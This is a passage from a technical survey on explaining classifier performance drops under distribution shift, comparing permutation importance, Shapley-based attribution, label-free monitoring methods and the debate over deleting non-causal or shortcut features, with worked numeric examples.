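On the original labels, a correction using less than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. In 87 other cases, an income model did worse in another US state. A correction using fewer than half of the features was enough in all of them, and many needed fewer than 5%. Lyu and colleagues caution that a small correction can restore performance even if the underlying change is not confined to those features.

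### Dividing a performance drop among its causes

An analyst may also want to know how much of a drop in performance each change caused. Zhang and colleagues calculate this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join.

1. Draw a causal graph of the variables. The graph splits their joint distribution into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes.
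2. For every subset of factors, define a hypothetical environment that takes those factors from the target and the rest from the source.
3. Estimate the model's performance in each hypothetical environment by reweighting source rows. Classifiers trained to tell source rows from target rows supply the weights.
4. Average the change in performance that each factor causes over all orders.

In the running example, the label is the direct cause of each feature. Only the distribution of S given the label differs between A and C, so the whole drop in accuracy, 0.224, is attributed to that distribution and none to C1 or C2.

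Suppose that in another target a faulty device also lowers C1's agreement with the label from 80% to 60%. The majority vote then has these accuracies:

| | S as in A | S as in C |
|---|---|---|
| C1 right in 80% of rows | 0.928 | 0.704 |
| C1 right in 60% of rows | 0.876 | 0.568 |

Changing S causes a drop of 0.224 if it happens first and 0.308 if C1 has already changed, so its share is the average, 0.266. C1's share is the average of 0.052 and 0.136, which is 0.094. The two shares add up to the full drop of 0.36, and permutation importances can't divide a drop in this way.

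The method needs the correct graph, labelled rows from both environments, measurements of every variable in the graph, and a source that covers every kind of row found in the target. If an analyst drew the arrows from the features to the label instead, the method would split the drop in the original comparison of A and C into 0.035 for the joint distribution of the features and 0.189 for the distribution of the label given the features. The total would still be correct, but the result would no longer identify S.

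Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a spurious variable that was not one of the model's inputs but could be inferred from two of them. When they changed that variable's link to the label, the method correctly attributed the whole change in accuracy to it. A competing method based on SHAP values failed because it could score only the model's inputs. Permutation importance can also score only the model's inputs, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

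They also examined a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the Midwest of the United States and tested in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data. The method assigned 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to the difference in patients' ages. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. The correct values for the other shares in that study are unknown.

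The estimates can be very imprecise. In a simulation where the true share of the changed link was 0.169, the typical error was about 0.18 with 1,000 rows and still about 0.04 with 50,000.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no causal graph and provides confidence intervals. The method first divides the drop between changes in the features and changes in the label's dependence on them. It then gives each variable a share of each part, according to how well a hypothetical shift in that variable alone explains where the losses changed. But the first step changes the features before the label's dependence on them, and this order affects the split. With C1, C2 and S treated as one block, 0.148 of the drop from A to C, about two thirds, would count as a change in the features, although A and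 C differ only in S's link to the label.

An overall drop in performance can also hide which subgroups it affects. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore first tests for subgroups with a large drop, then looks for shifts in particular variables that explain it. This would suit the earlier example of two wards, where S has opposite links to the label and zero overall importance.

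### Working without target labels

A hospital may need a diagnosis before it has any outcomes. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, propose Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE) for this situation:

1. Match the target rows to source rows so that the total squared distance between matched rows is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem.
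2. Give each target row the label of its match, and estimate the model's loss.
3. Restore subsets of a target row's features to the values in its match, and recompute the loss each time.
4. Use Shapley values to divide the change in loss among the features.

XPE assumes that the shift changes a row's features but not its label. If the label probabilities of matched rows differ by at most ε, and no loss exceeds 1, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss.

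Faulty measurements often fit this assumption. Suppose a recording error sets S to 0 in every row at a hospital that is otherwise identical to A. The majority vote's accuracy would fall from 0.928 to 0.80. XPE would match rows with the same values of C1 and C2, estimate the drop correctly and assign all of it to S. Permutation importance in the target would be zero for S because the column is constant, which could be mistaken for the loss of a link between S and the label.

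A reversed link violates the assumption. From A to C, the closest matches differ only in S, and only in rows where C1 and C2 agree. S doesn't affect the vote in those rows, so XPE would estimate no drop in accuracy, giving 0.928 when the true accuracy is 0.704.

Decker and colleagues also offer a version that uses the model's uncertainty about its predictions instead of the loss, so it doesn't need estimated labels. They tested both versions on four tabular datasets by replacing a quarter of the values in one column with the column's average. They measured the correlation between the damage assigned to that column and the actual change in loss. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, the correlation for XPE ranged from 0.03 to 0.43, with a median of 0.06. XPE beat both simpler methods in every case, though neither was permutation importance, and most of XPE's correlations are too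 low to be much use.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to unlabelled data, reweighting the source rows until chosen statistics of the features match the target's. Weights that depend only on the features can't fully account for a changed link between the features and the label. Matching the joint distribution of the features in C would give an estimated accuracy of 0.780, which is still too high.

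To explain a shift, Amoukou and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that could account for it, assuming that the other features keep the same distribution given this set and the label. In the running example, S alone fits that description. It equals C1 in 74% of rows in A but 32% in C, a difference that is visible without labels. But the unlabelled rows from C would look the same if every label were flipped. S would then agree with the label in 80% of rows, C1 and C2 in only 20%, and the vote's accuracy would be 0.296 instead of 0.704. The assumption favours the explanation in which S changed, because it needs only one feature to change, but confirming it requires labels.

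Even with labels, it can be unclear whether a column changed because the population changed or because the data pipeline did. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that existing methods for explaining performance changes don't explicitly separate the two. For example, if a partner hospital numbered the days of the week differently, the link between the day-of-week column and readmission would change just as it would under a different triage policy. Records of how each column was produced can show where such a fault originated, but not how much it affected the model.

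## What have tests on real classifiers found?

There is little direct evidence for the diagnostic. A few studies have computed a real classifier's permutation importance on data from a new environment, but none of those described here tested whether comparing importance between environments would reveal a known shortcut. The bike-sharing test came closest, because the researchers had decided in advance which features were spurious, but it used regression models instead of classifiers, with a separate model for each environment. Most of the evidence that features in real data stop predicting the outcome, or that their relationship with it reverses, comes from other methods.

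### Permutation importance on shifted data

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, studied detectors of hallucinations, which are false answers that a language model gives with confidence. For each answer, they recorded three groups of features: changes in the model's hidden states (its internal activations) from layer to layer, the same changes in its attention weights, and summaries of the probabilities it gave to possible next words. A small neural network used these features to classify the answer as a hallucination or not.

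In one study, researchers built detectors for six language models. They tested each detector on questions like those it was trained on, the same questions in another language (English or Arabic), a different set of Arabic questions, and questions that differed in both language and set. They shuffled each feature group in the test rows 20 times and recorded the average fall in AUROC.

When the language stayed the same, the detectors relied far more on hidden states than on the other two feature groups, even when the questions came from a different set. When the language changed, all three groups had small and similar importances. Alansari and colleagues conclude that transfer between languages is weak and that no single group carries a strong signal across languages.

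The published AUROCs also give the joint importance of all the features, which is the detector's AUROC minus 0.5. Shuffling every column by the same reordering of rows pairs each prediction with a random label, so the AUROC after shuffling is 0.5 on average. The table shows this joint importance for detectors trained on the English questions.

| Language model | AUROC in English | AUROC in Arabic | Importance of all features together in Arabic |
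|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.699 | 0.507 | 0.007 |
| Silma | 0.700 | 0.433 | −0.067 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.780 | 0.280 |
| Ministral | 0.715 | 0.634 | 0.134 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Aya | 0.829 | 0.734 | 0.234 |

For Allam, the features contribute almost nothing in Arabic, so we would expect small group importances. Weak transfer can't explain small importances for Phi-4-mini, because its detector did better in Arabic than in English. If its group importances are also small, the groups probably carry overlapping information, so the detector can still use the other two when one is shuffled.

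Silma's joint importance is negative, but this is weak evidence of a reversal because the test set has only 193 answers. With so few, chance alone typically moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.04. The detector trained in Arabic and tested in English had a similar AUROC, 0.439, but the questions were translations of the same ones, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Alansari and colleagues also found some negative importances for individual groups and interpreted them as a sign of uninformative or harmful features. That interpretation doesn't distinguish chance variation from a reversal.

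The detectors also changed partly between tests, because the researchers preprocessed the features differently. For tests within one language, they scaled the features using the training data. For tests across languages, they transformed the training and test features separately, so that each had a normal distribution. Some of the change in importance may come from this difference in preprocessing.

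The study also shows how much the choice of score matters. On the second Arabic question set, the Phi-4-mini detector had an F1 of 0.978 but an AUROC of only 0.570. A detector that called every answer a hallucination would get the same F1 if 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinations. Every feature importance measured by F1 would then be zero. AUROC avoids this problem, but with only nine correct answers, its standard error would be about 0.1.

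Evidence from hospitals is more reassuring about the models but less informative about the diagnostic. Marcinkevičs and colleagues used the Düsseldorf patients to compute permutation importance for their appendicitis classifier, a random forest. The three most important features were the diameter of the appendix, whether it was visible on ultrasound, and peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining. The same three features ranked highest in an earlier study of the Regensburg patients. White blood cell count and the percentage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, also had positive average importance.

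We would expect this if the classifier relied mainly on stable features, since a swollen appendix means much the same in both cities. However, the importances varied considerably more between bootstrap resamples in Düsseldorf than in Regensburg, so a moderate fall in one feature's importance would have been hard to detect. The slightly negative importances in the antidepressant study are similarly hard to distinguish from chance.

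In research on cognitive decline, Hüppi and colleagues and the related study *Predicting Continuous Cognitive Decline* both compute permutation importance in a cohort that the model was not trained on. They limit this analysis to the 15 most predictive features in the training cohort, which would keep a strong shortcut in the model. Hüppi and colleagues also shuffle blocks of correlated predictors together to reduce masking. These models predict a continuous score, so the results are not direct evidence about classifiers.

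### Network intrusion detectors

Intrusion detectors, which classify records of network traffic as harmless or malicious, would be a good test of the diagnostic because they often fail when the network changes. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes their failure on other datasets as a recurring problem. But the studies below either compute permutation importance within one dataset or compare datasets by another method.

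*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) computed permutation importance within single datasets and compared it with other measures. For decision trees trained on traffic from a 5G network, three measures ranked the same two features highest: a sequence number and a time-to-live value, which limits how many devices a packet can pass through. On another dataset, the top features differed widely between measures and between random seeds, so an analyst who examined only one trained model could easily suspect the wrong column.

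Agreement between measures doesn't show that a feature is stable. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes four models trained on traffic from a university network that relied almost entirely on time-to-live. Nearly all the machines that generated harmless traffic had the same value because of the network's layout, and the models did poorly on traffic from elsewhere. The researchers then collected data from a more varied mix of machines. Models trained on these data relied on a different shortcut, the initial window size in the return traffic, so they changed the data collection again.

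They found the window-size shortcut by inspecting decision trees, not by permutation importance. Their results don't prove that time-to-live is also a shortcut in the 5G data, but if it were, all three importance measures would still have ranked it highly, because it would predict the label throughout that dataset.

*Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about window size. It compares a model's SHAP values on its own dataset and on another, and calls window size a strong and generalisable indicator because it dominated in both. Window size may well be stable in those datasets, but SHAP values can't establish this, because they measure how much a feature moves the predictions, not whether it makes them more accurate. A feature whose link to the label had reversed could keep a high SHAP value while making the predictions worse. S does this in the running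 example, where shuffling it changes as many votes in environment C as in A.

The same caution applies to changes in SHAP values. In that study, connection state was almost twice as important across datasets as within one, while connection duration became less important. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) also found large changes in SHAP values when it tested a neural network on a second dataset. According to the paper, SHAP values can't explain why a model performs well on one dataset and badly on another. Permutation importance is better suited to explaining this, but it needs labelled traffic from the second network.

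Such a test would be fairly easy to set up with existing intrusion data. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) sorts 81 traffic features into five groups, which include six host identifiers, such as addresses, and six timestamps. The study compares separate models trained on different combinations of these groups, so it does not measure permutation importance. An analyst could instead keep one model fixed and shuffle each group in traffic from two networks.

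### Reversals found by other methods

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives the clearest example of a reversal, though it doesn't use permutation importance. Zhao used logistic regression to predict whether an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by using tools, will fail. The regression uses the number of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents in the record of each run. Zhao trained it on five collections of runs and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each collection in turn.

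These counts are the model's only features, so its AUROC minus 0.5 is again their permutation importance as a group.

| Collection | AUROC, trained and tested on this collection | AUROC, trained on the other five | Importance of the four counts together, trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.436 | −0.064 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.359 | −0.141 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.124 |
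| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.199 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.723 | 0.223 |
| Web navigation | 0.765 | 0.766 | 0.266 |

In tau-bench and SWE-Gym, the counts predict failure, but in the opposite direction from the one the model learned elsewhere. This is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test runs, because both 95% intervals for the AUROC are below 0.5. They are 0.392 to 0.481 for tau-bench (importances of −0.108 to −0.019) and 0.297 to 0.420 for SWE-Gym (−0.203 to −0.080). The tau-bench interval was still below 0.5 when Zhao resampled whole tasks instead of runs.

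The reversals also occurred with models other than logistic regression. The counts gave an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the six collections with gradient-boosted trees, and on two with a more flexible curve-fitting model. An analyst would have to shuffle the four counts separately to find out which of them reversed, but they are likely to be correlated, since all four tend to be higher in longer runs.

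Zhao also added four features computed by assuming that every step in a run relied on all the earlier steps. Under that assumption, the features depend only on the number of steps, so they contain no new information. When Zhao trained and tested the model on the web-navigation runs, adding them lowered its AUROC only from 0.765 to 0.754. When Zhao trained the model on the other collections, adding them lowered its AUROC on the web runs from 0.766 to 0.287. The group's importance, measured by retraining without it, was therefore −0.011 in the first case and −0.479 in the second.

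Fomin found that malicious-prompt classifiers performed worse when whole datasets were held out, but measured changes in coefficients, not permutation importance. The data resemble the earlier example of two hospitals with different disease rates, because eleven of the datasets each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset reveals the label. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

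Fomin found that 14 of the top 50 features (28%) for one language model were probable shortcuts. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention score was 0.5 or lower. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. These features come from a classifier that used a more interpretable version of the language model's activations and had an AUROC of 0.838 on held-out datasets. A different classifier, which used the raw activations, scored 0.912.

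The flagged features also did not explain the fall in performance. When Fomin disabled all 14, the AUROC on held-out datasets changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin attributes this to other features making up for the loss, and does not claim that the shortcuts caused the fall. Such masking could cause the same problem for permutation importance.

Tanaka and colleagues' study of algorithm selection gives unusually clean evidence that a model relies on fragile features, although it transformed the data instead of using permutation importance, and its model predicts a number rather than a class. Stretching the values in an optimisation problem changed 23 of the model's 59 features but left the algorithms' results identical on all 240 test problems. The model's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23, and this fall must come from its use of those 23 features, because nothing else had changed. Four other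 random stretches gave lower R² values, between −0.04 and 0.13.

The model made this mistake even though stretching didn't affect the other 36 features. Tanaka and colleagues also computed all the features from ranks, which stretching can't alter. A model that used only these rank-based features had an R² of 0.66 with or without stretching. When they gave a model both versions of the features, its R² after stretching was at most 0.25. Having stable features available does not stop a model from relying on fragile ones that predict better in training. Because the experiment changed all 23 affected features at once, it doesn't show how much each one contributed to the fall in R².

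### Does importance in the source predict the damage?

In the running example, source importances only partly show an analyst without target data which features would do the most harm if they failed. The importance of S in environment A, 0.128, equals the fall in accuracy in B, but accuracy falls by 0.224 in C and would fall by only 0.032 if S were still right in 80% of rows. Source importance measures how much accuracy depends on the link between S and the label, but not whether that link will weaken or by how much.

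Two benchmarks test a similar idea on many real datasets, but both rank features by their correlation with the label and not by permutation importance. The two rankings agree in a simple case. For a linear model fitted by least squares to features that are uncorrelated with one another, the coefficient of feature j is Cov(x_j, Y) / Var(x_j). Substituting this into the formula for importance on training rows gives

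importance of j = 2β_j² Var(x_j) = 2ρ_j² Var(Y)

where ρ_j is the feature's correlation with the label. When features are correlated with one another, the rankings can differ, for instance if the model ignores a column that is strongly correlated with the label.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, simulated the loss of features at test time on 12 datasets, eight of them for classification. They replaced each lost numerical feature with its training mean and each lost categorical feature with its most common value. Performance tended to fall more when the lost features had a higher total correlation with the label (the correlation between the total and the fall was 0.74). Losing a single strongly correlated feature also did more harm than losing a weakly correlated one, and losing a weak feature sometimes improved performance.

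Part of that 0.74 probably reflects the number of features lost, since each additional one raises the total correlation and usually lowers performance further. The result is also an average over many models. When 40% of the features were missing, accuracy on binary classification tasks fell by 21.8% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, but by only 3.1% for a neural network called NODE. NODE started out as one of the least accurate models, so its accuracy had less room to fall. But a feature's correlation with the label is the same whichever model uses it, so it can't explain why one model loses more accuracy than another. Permutation importance is specific to the model and might explain this better, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

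Cheng and colleagues also compared four ways of ranking features: two kinds of correlation, SHAP values and mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. The coefficients of agreement between rankings were between 0.49 and 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this agreement as high, but a coefficient of 0.6 means that two rankings order about 20% of feature pairs differently. The results for correlation may therefore not carry over to permutation importance.

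Replacing a feature with its mean simulates a missing column, not a reversed link to the label. In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) change the links themselves by selecting training rows from a representative dataset to strengthen, weaken or reverse a feature's coefficient in a linear model. They then train seven types of model on the selected rows and test them on representative rows, so the biased sample is the source and the full population is the target.

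Distorting the link between a feature and the label lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the model, when the feature was in the group most strongly correlated with the label. For a feature in the least correlated group, AUROC fell by less than 0.04. In regression tasks, R² fell by 0.18 to 0.29 for the most correlated group and by less than 0.07 for the least correlated. These comparisons use only seven binary classification datasets and 20 regression datasets, because the researchers could not produce every kind of shift in the rest of the benchmark's 200 datasets.

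The average AUROC loss across all the benchmark's classification tasks was larger, at 0.18 to 0.24, but the researchers had discarded training samples that reduced performance by less than 0.1. The average therefore does not represent the loss from a typical biased sample.

The damage is also hard to attribute to the chosen feature. In classification tasks, selecting rows to change one feature's coefficient typically changed the others too. The median combined change in the other coefficients was more than 100% of their original size. A feature strongly correlated with the label may do more damage partly because distorting that link disturbs more of the model.

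These results are also hard to apply to source importances because Rezaeimanesh and colleagues ranked the features before they distorted the training sample, so the ranking describes the population. An analyst would have only the distorted sample. If a feature's link to the label is much weaker there than in the population, the model will rely on it too little, and its permutation importance in the source will be low. The model would then do badly in the target because it underuses that feature, but a list of the most important source features would not include it.

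Outside knowledge can help identify some of the distorted coefficients. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues showed the coefficients to the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked which looked suspicious. On average, its top five picks included 37.4% of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random guesses. It did best on strengthened links (42.7%) and worst on weakened ones (32.7%).

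The same benchmark could provide the missing direct test of permutation importance. Each of its 6,489 classification shifts has a known target feature and labelled rows from both environments. A researcher could train a model on the biased sample, compute importances in both environments, and check how often the feature whose link was distorted shows the largest change in importance. The test would have to account for other links that changed along with it, or it would count some correct detections as false alarms.

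## Should a flagged feature be removed?

Deleting a flagged feature helps only if the model will be used often enough in environments where the feature's link to the label fails. In the running example, a model retrained without S uses only C1 and C2 and has an accuracy of 0.80 in every environment. Its accuracy is 0.128 lower than the majority vote's in A, the same in B and 0.096 higher in C.

A model may also serve several environments at once. If a share q of future rows comes from C and the rest from A, deleting S changes accuracy by

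0.096q − 0.128(1 − q)

This is positive once q exceeds 57%. Under log loss, deleting S helps once q exceeds 23%. The threshold is lower because the original classifier is so overconfident about S in C. A hospital that cares most about its worst environment would delete S if C were a realistic possibility, since the lowest accuracy is 0.80 without S and 0.704 with it.

*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) proposes a method that searches for feature sets with both a low average loss across environments and a low variance of that loss. These aims conflict in the running example. Averaged over A, B and C, the error rate is 0.189 with S and 0.20 without it, but only the classifier without S has the same error rate in every environment. The method predicted better in new environments than competing selection methods on synthetic and real tables.

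### Reducing reliance without deleting

An analyst can also keep the feature and make the model rely on it less. Suppose the analyst shuffles S in a second copy of the training rows from A, then trains on both copies. S now equals the label in 70% of the training rows, so its weight in the log-odds falls from 2.20 to 0.85.

| Classifier | Log loss in A | Log loss in B | Log loss in C | Accuracy in A, B and C |
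|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.193 | 0.650 | 0.993 | 0.928, 0.80, 0.704 |
| Trained on both copies | 0.254 | 0.416 | 0.537 | 0.928, 0.80, 0.704 |
| Retrained without S | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

The extra copy cuts the log loss in C by almost half and raises it only slightly in A. It does not improve accuracy, because S still determines the prediction whenever C1 and C2 disagree.

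Tanaka and colleagues tried a similar remedy in algorithm selection by adding stretched versions of the training problems. For algorithms that search using the order of the values, this raised the R² of models with fragile features from at most 0.28 to at least 0.53 on stretched test problems. It also lowered R² on the original problems, by up to 0.31 across all the algorithms they studied.

With enough labelled rows from C, retraining there is better than either remedy, because the new classifier can count S's vote in reverse.

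Deleting a useful feature by mistake tends to increase prediction error more than keeping a useless one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) created 3,450 synthetic regression tasks in which they knew the Markov boundary, the smallest set of columns that makes all the others redundant. Removing a column from this set raised the error more than adding a redundant one in every comparison they report. In a linear model, a redundant column adds an estimation error that shrinks as the training data grow, but more data can't replace the information in a missing column.

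However, their training and test rows followed the same distribution. A reversed shortcut is harmful rather than merely redundant, and adding source rows doesn't reduce the harm. The result therefore supports keeping a feature when the evidence against it is weak, such as near-zero importance in a small target sample, but not when its importance is clearly negative.

### Why a flag doesn't identify a cause

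Keeping only the features that cause the label is an unreliable way to make a classifier work across environments, and permutation importance can't identify those features. In the running example, the label causes all three features, as an illness causes its symptoms. C1 and C2 are stable even though neither is a cause, and a classifier restricted to causes would have no features and an accuracy of 0.50.

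Causal links can also change between environments. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

Deleting a non-causal feature can even make a model use the remaining features wrongly. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *When Shift Happens* with a label that depends on a feature X and a hidden variable U, where the average of U differs between environments. The label rises with X within each environment but falls with X across the pooled rows, so a regression on X alone learns the wrong direction. Adding a column that carries information about U improves predictions in new environments. Deleting that column because its values differ so much between environments would bring back the wrong slope for X.

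### Proxies that take over

After a flagged feature is removed, the retrained model may use the same shortcut through another column. Suppose the table also contains a column P that equals S in 90% of rows, whatever the label. While S is present, P adds nothing, so the best classifier ignores it. Without S, the best classifier in A is a majority vote of C1, C2 and P.

| | A (source) | B (target) | C (target) |
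|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with S | 0.928 | 0.80 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy after deleting S | 0.902 | 0.80 | 0.723 |
| Importance of P before deleting S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance of P after deleting S | 0.102 | 0 | −0.077 |
| Accuracy after deleting S and P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Deleting S alone recovers only 0.019 of the 0.096 that the shortcut costs in C. The first round of testing gave no warning about P, because the original classifier didn't use it. The analyst therefore has to test again after each deletion:

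1. Delete the flagged column and retrain on source rows by the same method.
2. Compute the importances again in the source and in each target, shuffling strongly correlated columns together in case several proxies mask one another.
3. If another column now fails in a target, decide whether to delete it too, and repeat.
4. Measure the final model's accuracy on target rows that played no part in these decisions.

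The last step matters because repeated testing on the same target rows will favour deletions that happen to suit those rows.

The analyst can also look for proxies in advance by training a model to predict S from the other columns, using only rows with the same label. In A, C1 equals S in 74% of rows only because both predict the label, but among rows with the same label, only P still predicts S. A column that predicts S may contain stable information of its own, and deleting the column would also remove that information.

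### Does every good model need the feature?

One model's reliance on a shortcut doesn't show whether another model could do equally well without it. Fisher and colleagues address this with model class reliance. They start from a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε, and collect every model in the class F whose expected loss is at most ε higher:

R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio of shuffled to original loss in the set:

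MCR(ε) = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in R(ε)

If the lower end is above 1, every model in the class that ignores the feature has a loss more than ε above the reference model's. If the lower end is 1 or less, at least one good model gains nothing from the feature.

This example uses environment A, with the majority vote as the reference model, all possible classifiers of C1, C2 and S as the class, and an ε of 0.03. Only four classifiers have an error rate within 0.03 of the vote's 0.072. The vote relies on S the least of the four, and shuffling S multiplies its error rate by 2.78. The classifier that relies on S the most repeats the value of S, and shuffling multiplies its error rate by 5, from 0.10 to 0.50. All four therefore rely on S, so the developer can't avoid the shortcut without giving up more than 0.03 in source accuracy.

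If we add a fourth feature, D, which equals the label in 90% of rows in every environment, the best classifier in A uses S and has an accuracy of 0.954. A majority vote of C1, C2 and D scores 0.928 without S, which is within the tolerance, so the lower end of the range falls to 1. Some good models now use the shortcut and others don't, and choosing this vote instead of the best classifier lowers accuracy in A by only 0.026. In C, the vote still scores 0.928, while the classifier with S scores 0.772 if it breaks ties by following C1.

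The range describes only the environment that supplied the data, so it can't show that a feature is a shortcut. It can also be misleading when columns are duplicated. The range for each copy of S has a lower end of 1 because a good model can use another copy instead, so the analyst should compute one range for all the copies together. The range is hard to compute for complex models. Fisher and colleagues provide procedures for linear and kernel-based regression, but describe the problem as open for neural networks.

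They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They couldn't examine the model itself, so they trained flexible models to predict its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and measured how much the accurate ones relied on race and sex. The results suggest that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

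### Evidence that spurious features do harm

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding a spurious feature to a linear regression can improve source performance and worsen target performance. In its setting, the spurious feature is the label plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between environments. Adding the feature always lowers the loss in the source, but raises it in the target if the noise changes enough.

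A one-feature case shows how much is enough. Let the label have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 1 in the source. Least squares gives the feature a coefficient of 0.5, which halves the squared loss from 1 to 0.5. If the noise has a variance of v in the target, the loss there is

0.25 + 0.25v

The feature is harmful once v exceeds 3. Moderate changes in the noise leave it useful, if less so than in the source.

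Comparing permutation importances across environments would miss this harm, because the feature's importance is exactly 1 for every value of v. Replacing the feature with its mean would reveal the harm.

Teney and colleagues also looked for the trade-off in real data. On tissue images from several hospitals, they retrained the last layer of neural networks many times and found that some models with lower source accuracy had higher target accuracy. They found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets, mostly text and images. The exception was a set of hospital readmission records, the data most like an ordinary table, where models that did better in the source mostly did better in the target too. These experiments varied the training rather than deleting features, so they show that a trade-off exists but not that deleting features resolves it.

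They also criticise the common practice of choosing models by source accuracy, because it can discard the models that would do best in other environments. In the running example, it would always keep S.

### Evidence for keeping all the features

Nastl and Hardt reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied 16 tabular classification tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to choose a set of features that almost certainly influence the label and a larger set that arguably do. They trained many types of model on each set and tested them in new environments, such as other regions or demographic groups.

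Models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the source and the new environments on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. The causal models often had very few features. They used four of 23 to predict income, and five of 7,491 to predict deaths in hospital. On seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. Adding features that the label influences improved the causal models' accuracy in new environments on all five tasks where such features were available.

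One of their robustness checks is closer to deleting a few suspect columns. They drew 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and almost none did significantly better in the new environment than the full set. The exceptions all came from a task that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill being tested. That feature is clearly a cause of the label, so a rule that keeps causal features would not have removed it.

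Random subsets are a weak test of targeted deletion, though. If only one feature in a large table is harmful, most subsets that exclude it will also exclude many useful features.

### Reconciling the two

The two results are compatible because Teney and colleagues' theorem concerns a feature whose link to the label changes a lot, while Nastl and Hardt removed features because they were not clearly causal, whether or not their link to the label had changed.

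In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks on which the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many features in the causal sets, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose links to the label changed most, while the links of many non-causal features hardly changed. They suggest that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that hidden variables disturbed the links. In a simulation, they reversed the links of all the non-causal features, and the causal model did better. That result follows almost directly from the design, but it shows that the real tasks lacked large changes across the non-causal features.

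Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks don't contain the kinds of shift that make spurious features harmful, so they can't show the benefit of removing such features. A strong positive correlation between models' source and target accuracy is a sign of this problem. In a later version of the paper, they recommend building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

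Even that correlation can hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correlation can arise from pooling different kinds of target examples, much as pooling two wards with opposite links hid the effect of S.

Some evidence of harm also comes from ordinary tables. *CAFE* (2026) used US census data from different states and years to test methods that construct new features from existing columns. In two of three shifts, a method guided by correlations did worse in the new environment than using the original columns alone.

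Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore a good reason not to delete a column merely because it doesn't cause the label. They apply much less to a column whose importance is clearly negative in the environment where the model will be used, because that is direct evidence of the kind of shift that most of these benchmarks seem to lack. Even then, the analyst should compare a model retrained without the column to the original on fresh rows from that environment before replacing the original.
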